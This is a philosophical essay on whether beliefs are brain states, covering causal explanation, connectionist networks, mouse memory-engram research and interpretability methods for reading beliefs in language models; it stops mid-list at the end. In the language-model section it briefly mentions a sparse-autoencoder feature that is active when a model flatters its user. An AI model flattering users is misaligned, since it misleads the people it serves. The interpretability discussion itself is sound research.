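Von Eckardt and Poland argue in *In Defense of the Standard View* that Baker dismissed the argument from causal explanation too quickly, and that it can still support the view that beliefs are brain states. Critics ask what makes it true that the woman would have behaved differently without the belief. A natural answer is that her brain would have been different. Baker can accept this and still deny that any part of the difference is the belief.

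Her view also has a more surprising drawback. She said in a 1993 paper that if the first step of Kim's argument threatens our ordinary explanations, we should reject that step. Haugeland's supporters can instead accept that every movement has a sufficient physical cause and say that explanations that cite beliefs describe what the movement depends on.

### Centres of gravity

Dennett's comparison of beliefs with centres of gravity shows how something can explain an event without producing it. Suppose a bookcase has heavy books on its top shelves and nothing on the bottom ones, and it falls over when a child pulls on it. It is true and useful to say that the bookcase fell because its centre of gravity was too high. If the books had been on the bottom shelves, the same pull wouldn't have brought it down.

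Gravity pulls on every book and every piece of wood in the bookcase, and the centre of gravity lets us work out the combined effect without adding up all those pulls. It isn't a second cause that competes with the individual pulls, so Kim's argument gives us no reason to call it irrelevant. Different books, or bricks, could have raised the centre of gravity to the same height, so the explanation covers many cases that differ physically.

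If beliefs are like this, "she believes that the glass contains water" sums up many facts about the woman in a way that lets us predict what she will do. That answers Dretske's question about why beliefs would be worth having. It won't satisfy Fodor, who thinks a belief is one of the pulls, not a summary of them. Gall (2014) draws on Dennett and Baker to argue that Fodor's picture misdescribes how we understand each other's actions.

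### Explaining by relations to the world

Neither Baker nor Dennett says much here about a belief's content, meaning what the belief is about. Content raises a separate problem, which Dretske illustrates with a vending machine. The machine accepts a quarter because of its size and weight. A good fake would work equally well, so it makes no difference that the real coin came from a United States mint. If the content of a belief depends on the believer's history and surroundings, it may likewise make no difference to how her muscles move.

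Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, answers that content explains something other than the movement of muscles. He imagines a man called Theo who wants to buy charcoal briquettes for his grill. Theo doesn't know what they are made of and might not recognise one, but he can find a dealer in the phone book and rely on what the dealer sells him. If the number is wrong, he can ask a neighbour. These routes involve very different movements but all lead to briquettes, and a theory that mentions only Theo's brain would miss this common result.

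The phone book and the dealer are physical things that affect Theo in ordinary ways, so nothing here acts at a distance. Lalor points out that his view fits Haugeland's global supervenience.

We can describe the woman's action in a similar way. Her brain explains why her right arm moved along a particular path, while her belief explains why she was trying to get water, which she could have done with either arm. But this may be true by definition. If reaching for a glass counts as trying to get water only because a desire for water caused it, we learn little from the explanation about how the desire caused anything.

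Dretske's own solution is that content explains how the brain came to be organised as it is. For example, a pupil has learned that raising her hand gets the teacher's attention. An inner state now triggers the movement because of its physical properties, but it acquired this role during learning because of what it indicated. Content therefore helps explain the behaviour, though critics object that this explanation is about the past, and we want to know why the pupil raises her hand now. The solution also requires an inner state for each belief that plays such a role, so it isn't available to someone who denies that such states exist.

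### One act and two reasons

In 1963 Davidson raised a problem for the view that reasons explain actions without causing them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a man might move his hand to swat a fly, to relieve a cramp or to wave to somebody. He may want to do all three but move it for only one of these reasons. All three would make the movement sensible, so something else must make one of them his actual reason. Davidson thought his actual reason must be the one that caused the movement.

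Suppose the glass on the woman's desk is standing on a letter. She believes that the glass contains water and that it will leave a wet ring on the letter. She is thirsty and wants to keep the letter clean, so either belief would justify picking up the glass. But she picks it up only because she is thirsty.

If the two beliefs are separate states in her brain, we can say that one helped trigger the movement while the other did nothing. Token identity alone doesn't guarantee that they are separate. If each belief is a condition of most of her brain, both conditions were present when she reached for the glass, and it may be unclear what it would mean to say that only one triggered the movement.

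Causing the movement isn't enough either. If the thought of drinking startled her so much that her arm jerked and hit the glass, her belief about the water would have helped cause the movement without being her reason for it. Davidson said that a reason has to cause an action in the right way, and he doubted that anyone could specify what that way is.

A simple test of dependence, on which a belief is her reason only if she wouldn't have picked up the glass without it, does worse. Suppose that if she hadn't believed the glass contained water, she would have thought of the letter and picked up the glass to save it. Then she would still have picked up the glass if she had lacked just one of these beliefs, whichever one it was, so neither belief passes the test.

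Baker could ask more detailed questions about the woman. If someone had slid the letter away while her hand was moving, she would have kept reaching. If nobody interrupts her, she will drink the water and may well put the glass back on the letter. We usually learn why someone acted from facts like these, which are about the whole person. But a defender of inner causes will say that they are only evidence of her reason, and that thirst was already her reason before anyone knew them.

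Curry has another answer, based on Ryle. In Curry's example, a student, Patrick, believes that a drink is both filling and delicious. If he fetches it because it is filling, he fetches it hungrily, and if he fetches it because it is delicious, he fetches it gluttonously. These are different actions, even if they would look the same on film. Similarly, the woman reaches for the glass thirstily, and her belief about the letter doesn't explain why she reaches for it.

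This helps only if we can explain "thirstily" without saying that thirst was her reason. We could mention the dryness in her mouth, her attention to the water and the way she imagines drinking it. That is a good answer, but these all happen in her at the time. Curry admits that such urges may be inner causes, and that explanations by belief may work only because they point to them. If so, Davidson's careful version could be true.

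Dennett's comparison is least helpful here. If a bookcase falls over with two piles of books on its top shelf, either of which would have made it unstable, we can't tell from its centre of gravity which pile was responsible. Dennett, like Baker, would look for further patterns in what the woman does. If these fitted both reasons equally well, he would probably say what he says about Ella, that there is no further fact. The environment doesn't settle the matter either, because the woman is related to the water and to the letter in the same ways whichever belief she acts on. Lalor would therefore also have to consider what she would have done next.

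People who reject inner belief states can therefore draw the distinction most easily by accepting inner events. On this view, we describe her correctly when we say she has beliefs about the water and the letter, and the belief about the water was her reason because she felt thirsty and noticed the water. But Kim's argument applies to the feeling and the noticing, which again gives us a strong motive for saying that they are events in her brain. Token identity might then be true of events but false of lasting beliefs.

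Anyone who explains actions without inner events, as well as without inner states, has to accept that there is sometimes no fact about which reason someone acted on. This is easy to accept when someone drinks a glass of water, but harder when a man who loves his rich aunt and expects to inherit her money wonders which of these is why he visits her. A defender of inner states can say that his question has an answer even if he never finds it, but only if one of the two can produce the visit in his brain while the other has no effect. Beliefs can explain actions even if brains don't work like that.

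## Does each belief have its own part of a brain or network?

Whether brains work like that is partly an empirical question. If the man's affection for his aunt and his hope of her money have separate bases in his brain, researchers might one day discover which was active when he set out to visit her. If his brain stores all his beliefs and desires mixed together in one place, there may be no such fact to discover.

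In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) used the second possibility to argue that if a certain kind of network is the right model of human memory, nobody has ever believed anything. This is a form of eliminativism, the view that some of the mental states we ordinarily talk about don't exist.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* contrasts light with demons. When physicists found that light is electromagnetic radiation, nobody concluded that light didn't exist. But nothing in modern accounts of mental illness is enough like a demon to deserve the name, so we say that demons never existed. Eliminativists expect us to conclude the same about beliefs. They agree with dualists that beliefs aren't brain states, but they don't think beliefs could be anything else.

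### Functional discreteness

According to Ramsey and colleagues, common sense treats beliefs as functionally discrete, meaning that someone can gain or lose one belief while the rest stay the same, and that one belief can be active while another is inactive.

Suppose Henry wakes from a nap and has forgotten that his car keys are in the refrigerator. We think it possible that he has forgotten nothing else. Or suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows the hotel is closed for the season and the train no longer runs, and concludes that the butler is lying. We assume there is a fact about whether Clouseau worked this out from what he knew about the hotel, the train or both, just as we assume there is a fact about why the woman picked up her glass.

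Many psychological models of memory stored each belief separately. In a "semantic network", for example, each remembered proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A programmer can delete one node and leave the others alone. It also makes sense to ask which nodes were active during a search, since a search may end without reaching the node for "cats have paws".

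### Two small networks

Ramsey and colleagues built a different sort of model, a connectionist network. It consists of simple units, each with a numerical level of activity. A unit's activity depends on the activity of the units that feed into it, the strengths (or "weights") of the connections from them, and a number called the unit's bias.

Their Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit. If each unit connected to every unit in the next layer, as is usual, the network had 68 connections and five biases, or 73 adjustable numbers. A string of 16 0s and 1s stood for each proposition, with eight digits for the subject and eight for the rest. For example, "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111.

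The researchers trained the network on 16 propositions, ten of them true and six false, such as "Fish have legs". A learning procedure adjusted the weights and biases until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also gave the right output for two propositions outside its training set, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

It is hard to say where Network A stores the information that dogs have fur, because many of its weights and biases contribute to each output, and each weight or bias contributes to the outputs for many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way, but added a seventeenth proposition, "Fish have eggs." The two networks differed in many places, and none of the differences corresponded to the extra proposition.

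They concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether such a network used one piece of stored information and not another. If Clouseau's memory works like this, no state in his head could be the belief about the hotel, inactive while he used the belief about the train. And if no one's head contains separate states of this kind, there are no beliefs as common sense conceives of them.

Networks that start from different random weights usually end up with different weights even after identical training. So the differences between Networks A and B don't show what would change if Network A itself learned one more thing.

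Ramsey and colleagues also point out that indefinitely many networks could store the information that dogs have fur, and that these networks share no feature that connectionist theory could describe. This is a problem for type identity but not for token identity. Fodor made a similar point about the physical forms of money, and still held that each payment is a physical event.

They defend only a conditional claim, and don't say whether human memory is like Network A. Someone who is certain that people have beliefs can therefore accept the conditional and conclude that human memory isn't like Network A. Another reason to doubt the model is that Henry can remember where his keys are after being told once, while a network like this would need extensive retraining.

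### Looking for beliefs in the activity

Several critics suggested that Ramsey and colleagues had looked for beliefs in the wrong place, and that a belief might be a pattern of activity across the hidden units. When the input to Network A was "Dogs have fur", the activity levels of its four hidden units were 21, 75, 73 and 12. These numbers define a point in a four-dimensional space, and each proposition has its own point.

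Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last too long to be patterns of activity. You have probably believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, but a network has the relevant pattern only while it is processing that input, and it can have only one pattern at a time. This is a good objection to the claim about lasting beliefs, but it doesn't count against token identity for events. If a person's brain worked like Network A, the event of suddenly thinking that dogs have fur could be the event of her brain entering a certain pattern, even though all her stored information was mixed together.

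The critics next suggested that a lasting belief is the disposition to produce the pattern. Dispositions last long enough, but Ramsey and colleagues say they aren't separate enough. The same weights give the network all its dispositions, so we can't say that one contributed to an inference while another did not.

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed settling such questions by asking what would have happened without each belief. Stich replies in *Do True Believers Exist?* that if Clouseau hadn't known about the train, he might well have remembered the hotel and drawn the same conclusion. The woman's two reasons for picking up the glass raised the same difficulty.

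A network might also store propositions separately in a way nobody has noticed. A computer running a word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across its memory, making the sentence hard to locate by inspecting the memory, yet the computer can still erase that sentence and no other. Ramsey and colleagues concede that a hidden code like this in networks like theirs would seriously undermine their argument, but they think it is up to their critics to find one.

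Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, responded with a network as a counterexample. An even smaller network, made up for illustration, shows how spread-out information can still be separable. It has two input units and one output unit, with connections of strength *a* and *b*. The input for "the shop is shut" is (1, 2), so the output is *a* + 2*b*. The input for "the bank is open" is (2, 1), so the output is 2*a* + *b*. An output of 3 means "yes", and an output of 0 means the network doesn't have the information.

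| What the network stores | *a* | *b* | Output for the shop | Output for the bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both propositions | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Only the shop | −1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Only the bank | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network stores the information about the shop by meeting the condition *a* + 2*b* = 3, and the information about the bank by meeting the condition 2*a* + *b* = 3. These are two conditions of the same pair of connections, as tension and temperature are two conditions of one guitar string. Neither connection belongs to either proposition. We can erase one proposition without affecting the other, but we have to change both connections to do it.

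This is why distributed storage doesn't by itself refute token identity. The identity theorist can say that each belief is a different physical condition of the whole network. A critic may object that the connections are spread out and only the sums are separate, so nothing in the example is both. That seems true, but token identity doesn't require a belief to be a set of connections.

Two objections are better. First, Network A has hidden units, and its output for "Cats have legs" depended on training with other propositions, so its information may not separate so neatly by proposition. Second, we found the condition *a* + 2*b* = 3 only by asking which question it answers. Someone who studied the connections without knowing the code would have no reason to single out that sum from all the others. Haugeland could therefore accept that the condition exists and still doubt that it is a physical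 item in any interesting sense.

### Does common sense require separate parts?

Other critics accept that the networks have no discrete parts for beliefs, but deny that this conflicts with anything we ordinarily think. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, allows that beliefs are discrete causes of behaviour. In Egan's view, it doesn't follow that whatever realises them in the brain must be discrete as well. Geneticists treat the gene for sickle-cell anaemia as one thing with a distinct effect, even if the chemical structure that realises it has no distinct role in biochemistry. (The example isn't ideal, because a gene does have its own place on a chromosome.)

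Egan also points out that six-year-olds are good at working out what other people believe, though there is no evidence that they have any opinion about how brains store beliefs. Adults don't seem to share an opinion about this either. Only a much stranger discovery would show that we have no beliefs, for example that Martians were moving our limbs and mouths by remote control.

Clark goes further in *Dealing in Futures*, where he treats a statement about what someone believes as a comment on the skills of the whole person. Anything with such a wide range of skills probably relies on many specialised systems, so we should expect its inner workings to look fragmented. Bogdan (2015) likewise denies that common sense commits us to any particular design for the mind, and describes it as a practice of sharing information about each other.

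These replies handle the example of Henry's keys well. Egan even doubts that people ever lose exactly one belief, since someone who forgets that he unplugged the phone also forgets that he unplugged something. The Clouseau example is harder for them to handle. If beliefs are causes, as Egan says, then something has to make it true that one of his beliefs was active and the other was not, and a theory of how the brain realises beliefs should allow for that.

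Stich came to doubt that, if common sense is wrong about discreteness, anything follows about whether beliefs exist. On one theory of reference, a word refers to whatever fits most of what people say about it, so if people are wrong enough about beliefs, beliefs don't exist. On another, a word can refer to something that people have badly misdescribed. "Belief" might then name an inner state quite unlike what we expected, but by the same reasoning "phlogiston" might have named oxygen. Stich thinks that no theory of reference is correct for such cases, and that eliminativism is therefore probably neither true nor false.

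### Lewis's map

In *Reduction of Mind*, David Lewis (1994) raises a different doubt about whether beliefs are discrete. He asks us to imagine a sheet of paper that shows, among other things, that the suburb of Collingwood is east of Fitzroy, another suburb. If the sheet is covered with sentences, we may be able to tear off a scrap that contains only this information. If it is a map, any piece large enough to show that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy will also show something about their shapes and sizes, and that they share a border.

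A hologram of the map is even less like a page of sentences. If we break the hologram, each piece still shows how all the suburbs are arranged, only more blurred. Lewis says that connectionist networks also differ from a page of sentences in this way.

According to Lewis, if the mind represents the world as a map does, then "beliefs" is a "bogus plural". People would then have beliefs the way they have the blues or the mumps, and nobody asks how many blues someone has. We could still say that a man has the single belief that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy if he has any mental map on which it is. But Lewis thinks this condition covers too many different maps to be a cause of anything. In his view, when we say that the man turned right because he believed this, we should mean that his whole system of beliefs made him turn, and that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy according to that system.

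Lewis defended type identity and thought that philosophers had no need to retreat to token identity. His example suggests that someone could identify a person's whole system of beliefs with a state of her brain, yet deny that any particular part of that state is her belief about the shop. On that view, the problem with token identity is that there may be no individual beliefs to identify with anything.

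Lewis's point is strongest for facts that overlap, like the position and shape of one suburb. Facts about places far apart are on different parts of a map, and a driver can look at one part without looking at the other. So even if Clouseau's memory is like a map, he might be able to consult what he knows about the railway and ignore what he knows about the hotel.

### Tagging one memory in a mouse

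None of these arguments shows how real brains store information. The psychologist Karl Lashley spent decades removing pieces of the brains of rats and monkeys to find out where memories are. He found that the amount of tissue he removed affected learning, but that no single piece was essential for it (Zaki and Cai, 2024, *Memory engram stability and flexibility*). He concluded that memory has no particular location in the brain.

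Neuroscientists can now tag the neurons that are active while a mouse learns something, using genes that switch on when a neuron is very active. The tag includes a light-sensitive protein, so researchers can later turn those neurons on or off by shining light into the brain. They call the lasting trace of a memory an engram.

Zaki and Cai describe two classic studies of mice that had received electric shocks in a particular box. In one, silencing the tagged cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, disrupted the animals' recall. In the other, stimulating the tagged cells while the mice were in a harmless place made them freeze, as mice do when afraid.

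Tags of this kind usually mark all the cells that are active over several minutes or hours. *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning* (Pouget, Morier and colleagues, 2026) used a faster method that tags active cells only while a light is on. The researchers first tagged cells in part of the hippocampus that were active in the five minutes after the first shock. The next day, stimulating these cells in a neutral box made the nine mice freeze. Stimulation did not have this effect on seven mice without tagging, or on ten mice whose cells they had tagged in a different box without shocks.

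They then divided the training into four periods and tagged a separate group of mice in each:

| When the researchers tagged cells | Mice | Did stimulating the cells cause more freezing? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shocks | 12 | No |
| During the shocks | 8 | Yes |
| While the mouse was freezing | 14 | Yes |
| While it was not freezing | 8 | No |

The proportion of tagged cells was similar in all four groups, so it mattered which cells the researchers stimulated, not just how many. In a further experiment, they put mice back in the original box and silenced the tagged cells. The mice froze less only when the silenced cells were the "shock" or "freezing" cells.

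An experiment with two memories is a more direct test of discreteness. In *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation*, each mouse met one stranger and then, 48 hours later, another. Researchers kept it awake for six hours after each meeting. Mice normally spend more time exploring an animal they don't know, but six days after the first meeting these mice showed no preference, as if they remembered neither stranger. The researchers had tagged cells during the first meeting in one group and during the second in another. When they stimulated the tagged cells, the mice in both groups spent more time with the stranger from the untagged meeting, which suggests that they now recognised the stranger from the tagged one.

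So researchers can bring back one memory without bringing back a very similar one, which is close to what Ramsey and colleagues meant by functional discreteness. This also supports token identity, because the researchers picked out the cells by when they were active, without first interpreting the mouse's behavior. In that respect a memory is more like one of the electrician's lamps than like a loop.

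*Optogenetics in neurobiology and neurodegenerative disorders*, a recent review, says that such experiments give direct evidence that discrete populations of neurons encode specific memories. There are several reasons to be more cautious:

- **The tagged cells may be a trigger.** Jou, Hurtado and colleagues (2025), in *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity*, found that untagged cells also changed their firing during stimulation, and that pairs of cells kept their usual relationships. The hippocampus responded with its own organised activity and did not simply copy the pattern that the light imposed. A key can start one car and not another, but the key isn't the engine.
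- **Memories share cells.** According to Zaki and Cai, mice tend to link two experiences that happen within a few hours, because many of the same neurons store both. In one study, the shared cells were necessary for the link between two memories but not for either memory alone. Memories can therefore overlap in the brain and still be separable.
- **There is more than one candidate.** Pouget and colleagues describe the groups of cells active in different periods as non-overlapping. If stimulating either the "shock" cells or the "freezing" cells is enough to produce fear, neither group has a better claim to be the memory. An identity theorist would probably have to say that the memory includes both, along with cells in other parts of the brain.
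- **Cells are not memories.** The neurons existed before the mouse learned anything, so by Leibniz's Law the memory can't be the neurons themselves. It could be a state they are in, such as the strength of the connections between them.

A mouse's fear of a box is also very different from the belief that a shop is shut. The woman's belief depends on what she knows about shops, notices and opening hours, and she uses much of the same knowledge to think about the bank. Tagging experiments suggest that a brain can store two episodes separately, but beliefs that share so many concepts may be harder to separate.

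### When the neurons change and the skill doesn't

A stable memory may not depend on the same neurons for long. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* describes a study by Driscoll and colleagues of mice that had already learned to run a T-shaped maze almost perfectly. Neurons in the parietal cortex each responded most strongly at a particular place in the maze, but over days and weeks the preferred places shifted. A decoder, a program that reads information from neural activity, was trained on one day's data and became less accurate on days further from that one. Neuroscientists call this representational drift.

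Drift also occurs outside mazes. In *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex*, researchers showed six mice the same moving stripes on 12 to 15 days over a month. The more time passed between two sessions, the less similar the neurons' responses were.

If a mouse has the same thought about the maze on Monday and on Friday, but different neurons are active, then that kind of thought isn't identical with activity in a particular set of neurons, even in one animal. This is a case of multiple realisation, and it supports Brandom's suggestion that the realiser of a mental state might differ for each individual at each time. The case is compatible with token identity for events, because Monday's thought could be one neural event and Friday's another.

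Drift is a bigger problem for identity claims about lasting states. Suppose a mouse knows its way through the maze for a month, and an identity theorist says this knowledge is a state of the neurons that were active on the first day. If most of those neurons later respond to other places or stop responding, the mouse still knows its way after that neural state has ended.

Some of the drift may not be real. The mice in the maze may have looked at different things on different days, which would change their neurons' responses. Zaki and Cai describe a study of flying bats in which the apparent drift disappeared once the researchers accounted for the exact flight paths. In another study, the responses of motor cortex neurons drifted while mice learned a task involving smells, but were very stable once the mice were experts. However, responses to smells in a different part of the cortex drifted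 over a month, even when one of the smells was made important by pairing it with a shock.

Drift also varies greatly between neurons. *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift* notes that some neurons keep the same preferences for days while others change, so the stable neurons might carry the memory. The memory might instead be stored in the connections between neurons. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* proposes a way for activity to drift while those connections stay the same. If that happens in real brains, changes in activity don't show that the stored state has changed.

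Alternatively, the memory may consist in relations among patterns of activity. When someone turns a map on a table, every town moves but the distances between the towns stay the same. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* reports earlier evidence that drift within a brain region is often like this, with individual neurons changing their responses while the relations between the population's states stay the same. Zaki and Cai suggest that memories may therefore not need discrete sets of neurons, as long as other parts of the brain can still interpret the activity.

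An identity theorist can accept any of these accounts. A memory could be a state of different neurons at different times, as the upper loop of the scrolling 8 consisted of different points at different times. It could also be a state of the whole population of neurons, as the information about the shop was a state of both connections in the two-connection network.

Drift may prevent neuroscientists from finding a belief once and then keeping track of it. If they can follow the preserved relations from day to day using neural recordings alone, they can identify the memory in neural terms, and token identity will look plausible for lasting states as well as for events. If they have to check what the animal knows each day before they can tell which activity matters, they can still find a neural condition for every memory, but only in the way that we found *a* + 2*b* = 3.

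## What belief and goal ascriptions to language models describe

People talk about chatbots much as they talk about each other. A user might say that a chatbot thinks the shop is shut, or that it wants to please her. Such remarks could name a state inside the large language model, the artificial network behind the chatbot, or they could describe a pattern in what the chatbot does. Neuroscientists can record from only some of a mouse's neurons at once, but researchers can read every number in an artificial network, change any of them, and run the same input again to see the effect.

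In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act separately. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), only the dispositions matter to interpretivists and dispositionalists. Token identity also requires an internal state.

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates the list in a series of layers. At each layer, a process called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The model uses the final list for the last token to calculate how likely each possible next token is. A program picks a likely one, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

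These calculations depend on the model's weights, which stay fixed during a conversation, while new activations appear with every token. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connects this with the difference between lasting beliefs and passing thoughts. He suggests that a neural network's weights would encode what the system believes even when the belief is inactive, and its activations would encode an active judgement. So token identity could again be true of events but not of lasting states.

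### Reading a state and changing it

The usual tool for reading a model's internal states is a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the model's activations. To look for beliefs, they proceed roughly like this:

1. They collect statements that are clearly true or clearly false, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly".
2. They feed each statement to the model and record the activations at one layer, often those for the last token.
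3. They train the probe to tell the true statements from the false ones. It typically calculates a weighted sum of the activations, and it never receives the statement itself.
4. They test the probe on new statements.

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) compares this to working out from a brain scan whether somebody believes a claim. A probe can do well on such a test without detecting anything like belief. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes that were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but none of the statements contained a "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. The probes had presumably detected some other feature that went with truth in the original set.

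Even a perfectly accurate probe may be reading information that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model has just two activations, *x* and *y*. True statements produce the pair (2, 2) and false ones produce (−2, −2), so a probe that looks only at *x* is always right. If the later layers use only *y*, changing *x* from 2 to −2 for a true statement will make the probe classify the statement as false, but the model's output won't change.

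Researchers therefore have to change the state as well as read it. Chalmers describes an experiment with a network that had learned to play the board game Othello. Using probes, researchers could read from its activations which squares held black or white tiles. When they changed the activations from the pattern for a black tile on square e4 to the pattern for a white one, the network's next moves suited a board with a white tile there. This is good evidence that the network used an internal representation of the board.

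### Logging a system's thoughts

Chalmers proposes going much further than the Othello experiment with "thought logging", building a second system that lists an AI system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. The log for a chess program might record that the program has the goal of winning, judges with 80% confidence that a certain queen move would win, and then has the goal of making that move.

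To ascribe a belief or goal to a system, we need to know more than which concepts are active. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the system could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". We also need to know the system's attitude toward what it represents, because believing that a war has started is very different from having the goal of starting one.

A complete log may be impossible because a system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, which gives it infinitely many beliefs. Chalmers suggests listing only the active attitudes or the most important ones.

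Chalmers assesses four existing methods:

| Method | How it works | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | Researchers disturb the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", then restore them in different places to see what brings back the answer "Paris" | It handles one fact at a time, depends heavily on the wording, and so far covers only belief |
| Probes | Researchers train a classifier on activations | They need to know the right answers in advance and usually need a new probe for each proposition. It isn't clear how to extend the method to goals |
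| Sparse auto-encoders | A second network re-describes the activations using a huge number of units, very few of which are active at once | The units mostly correspond to concepts, not to whole propositions or attitudes |
| Chain of thought | Researchers read the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer | The reasoning is often inaccurate and incomplete, and not all systems reason in this way |

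Causal tracing is the most relevant to token identity, because researchers have also used it to edit what a model seems to believe. One such edit seems to have changed how a model continues certain phrases without changing a belief. After researchers altered the relevant layer, the model's outputs placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and included advice to fly there to see it. But when they gave the model the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Somebody who believed that the tower was in Rome would surely think of it.

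Sparse auto-encoders raise a different difficulty, because it can be unclear whether one of their units represents a concept or a habit. One of these networks had 34 million units, with only about a hundred active at a time. One unit responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model talked obsessively about the bridge. Another was active when the model was flattering its user. Chalmers points out that this unit may be for the habit of flattery and not the concept, since one can flatter people without having the concept. Similarly, Dennett's chess program tended to get its queen out early without representing that aim.

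Combining several probes comes closer to extracting whole propositions. One probe finds names, such as Greg, another finds countries, such as Italy, and a third finds which name goes with which country. Together they yield propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy." If this worked in general, it would suggest that models have something like Fodor's inner sentences, with parts that can recur in different combinations. So far it works only for a few kinds of fact specified in advance.

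Thought logging doesn't depend on Fodor being right, though. Chalmers says that a system can have beliefs and goals even if it isn't designed around them. He also describes an ideal extension, "mechanism logging", which would add the internal mechanisms responsible for each attitude wherever possible. Token identity implies that every actual attitude in the log has a corresponding physical state. If Haugeland is right, the log could be accurate even though many entries would have to omit the mechanism.

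### When is an internal state a belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions. Each is a matter of degree, and the better an internal state meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief:

- **Accuracy.** On subjects where we would expect the model to be right, what we read from the state should mostly be true.
- **Coherence.** If the model represents "Paris is in France" as true, it should represent "Paris is not in France" as false. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should make no difference.
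- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the state should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use.** The model should use the state to produce its output, in the way that a believer uses beliefs.

They illustrate use with a model that advises someone to take an umbrella on a rainy day, rather than a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the pattern for false statements and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the state as a belief.

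A state that met all four conditions would resemble Fodor's belief box more than a single belief, because it would be a general way of marking statements as true. The belief that umbrellas keep people dry would be the marking of that statement, and each marking would be an event in the activations. This would support token identity for active judgements, but we would learn little from it about what the model believes when nobody has mentioned umbrellas.

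Uniformity is the condition that current models are least likely to meet. Herrmann and Levinstein describe work by Marks and Tegmark in which the pattern for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that they require uniformity partly for our convenience, since without it we wouldn't know where to look for the next belief. Token identity doesn't require uniformity, because different beliefs could be different kinds of internal state.

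They also accept that on many theories, belief doesn't require any internal representation. They looked inside models because they thought, in 2024, that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. They thought that if no internal state met their conditions, it probably wouldn't be very useful to say that language models have beliefs.

### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

There is now evidence that ascribing beliefs to a language model can be useful even without examining its internal states. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether they could predict what a model will do by assuming it has a certain degree of belief. They used three settings: deciding whether to test a patient for chronic kidney disease, judging whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and forecasting which of two conditions in a social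 science experiment would produce the higher result.

In each setting they gave the model 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases. They asked for a numerical probability in one prompt, a rating on a five-point scale in two, and a decision in the other 13. For some decisions they specified the stakes. For example, a bet that gains two points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise is worth taking if the probability of disease is above one third.

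Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number, *z*, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. It stands for the model's degree of belief and runs from 0 to 1. For a yes-or-no decision, their formula is:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(*z*)

Here logit(*z*) is the natural logarithm of *z*/(1 − *z*), and α and β are numbers estimated for each prompt. In a made-up example where α is 2.77 and β is 4, the chance of a "yes" is about 6% when *z* is 0.2, 50% when *z* is one third, and about 94% when *z* is 0.5. The model therefore acts almost as if it had a threshold at one third.

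To test the idea, they estimated *z* from a model's answers about probability and used it to predict the decisions, and then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of comparisons in the right order (guessing would get 50%) and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Adding a second hidden number did not noticeably improve the predictions. For the best models, the single probability the model gave when asked was over 90% as useful for prediction as all the other answers together.

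Weaker models did much worse, and their decisions often depended on how a choice was framed. For instance, they often needed a higher degree of belief to say "yes" to a bet than to an equivalent choice that did not mention betting.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn against concluding too much from behaviour. They compare seeing a mind behind fluent text to seeing faces in clouds, and argue that better performance may only strengthen the illusion. This is a good objection to trusting one's impression of a chatbot. It has less force against Smolin and Wilder, whose predictions could have failed, and often did for the weaker models. But as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge, a sceptic can accept every prediction and still deny that *z* measures a belief.

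They also leave open whether a belief needs a particular kind of internal state. Something in the model presumably explains why a single number, *z*, predicts 16 answers, but it need not be a single event, since each answer was a response to a different prompt. The answers certainly shared the model's weights and the description of the case. *z* is like a centre of gravity in that it sums up how the model would respond to a case, and nobody had to find it among the activations.

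### Which thing has the belief?

If a chatbot has beliefs, it isn't obvious what has them. To study this, Smolin and Wilder had two models write several pieces of reasoning about each case, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from which piece of reasoning the model was continuing. Copies of one model can therefore differ in what they believe, although answers from one line of reasoning still helped to predict answers from another.

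Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, compare several candidates:

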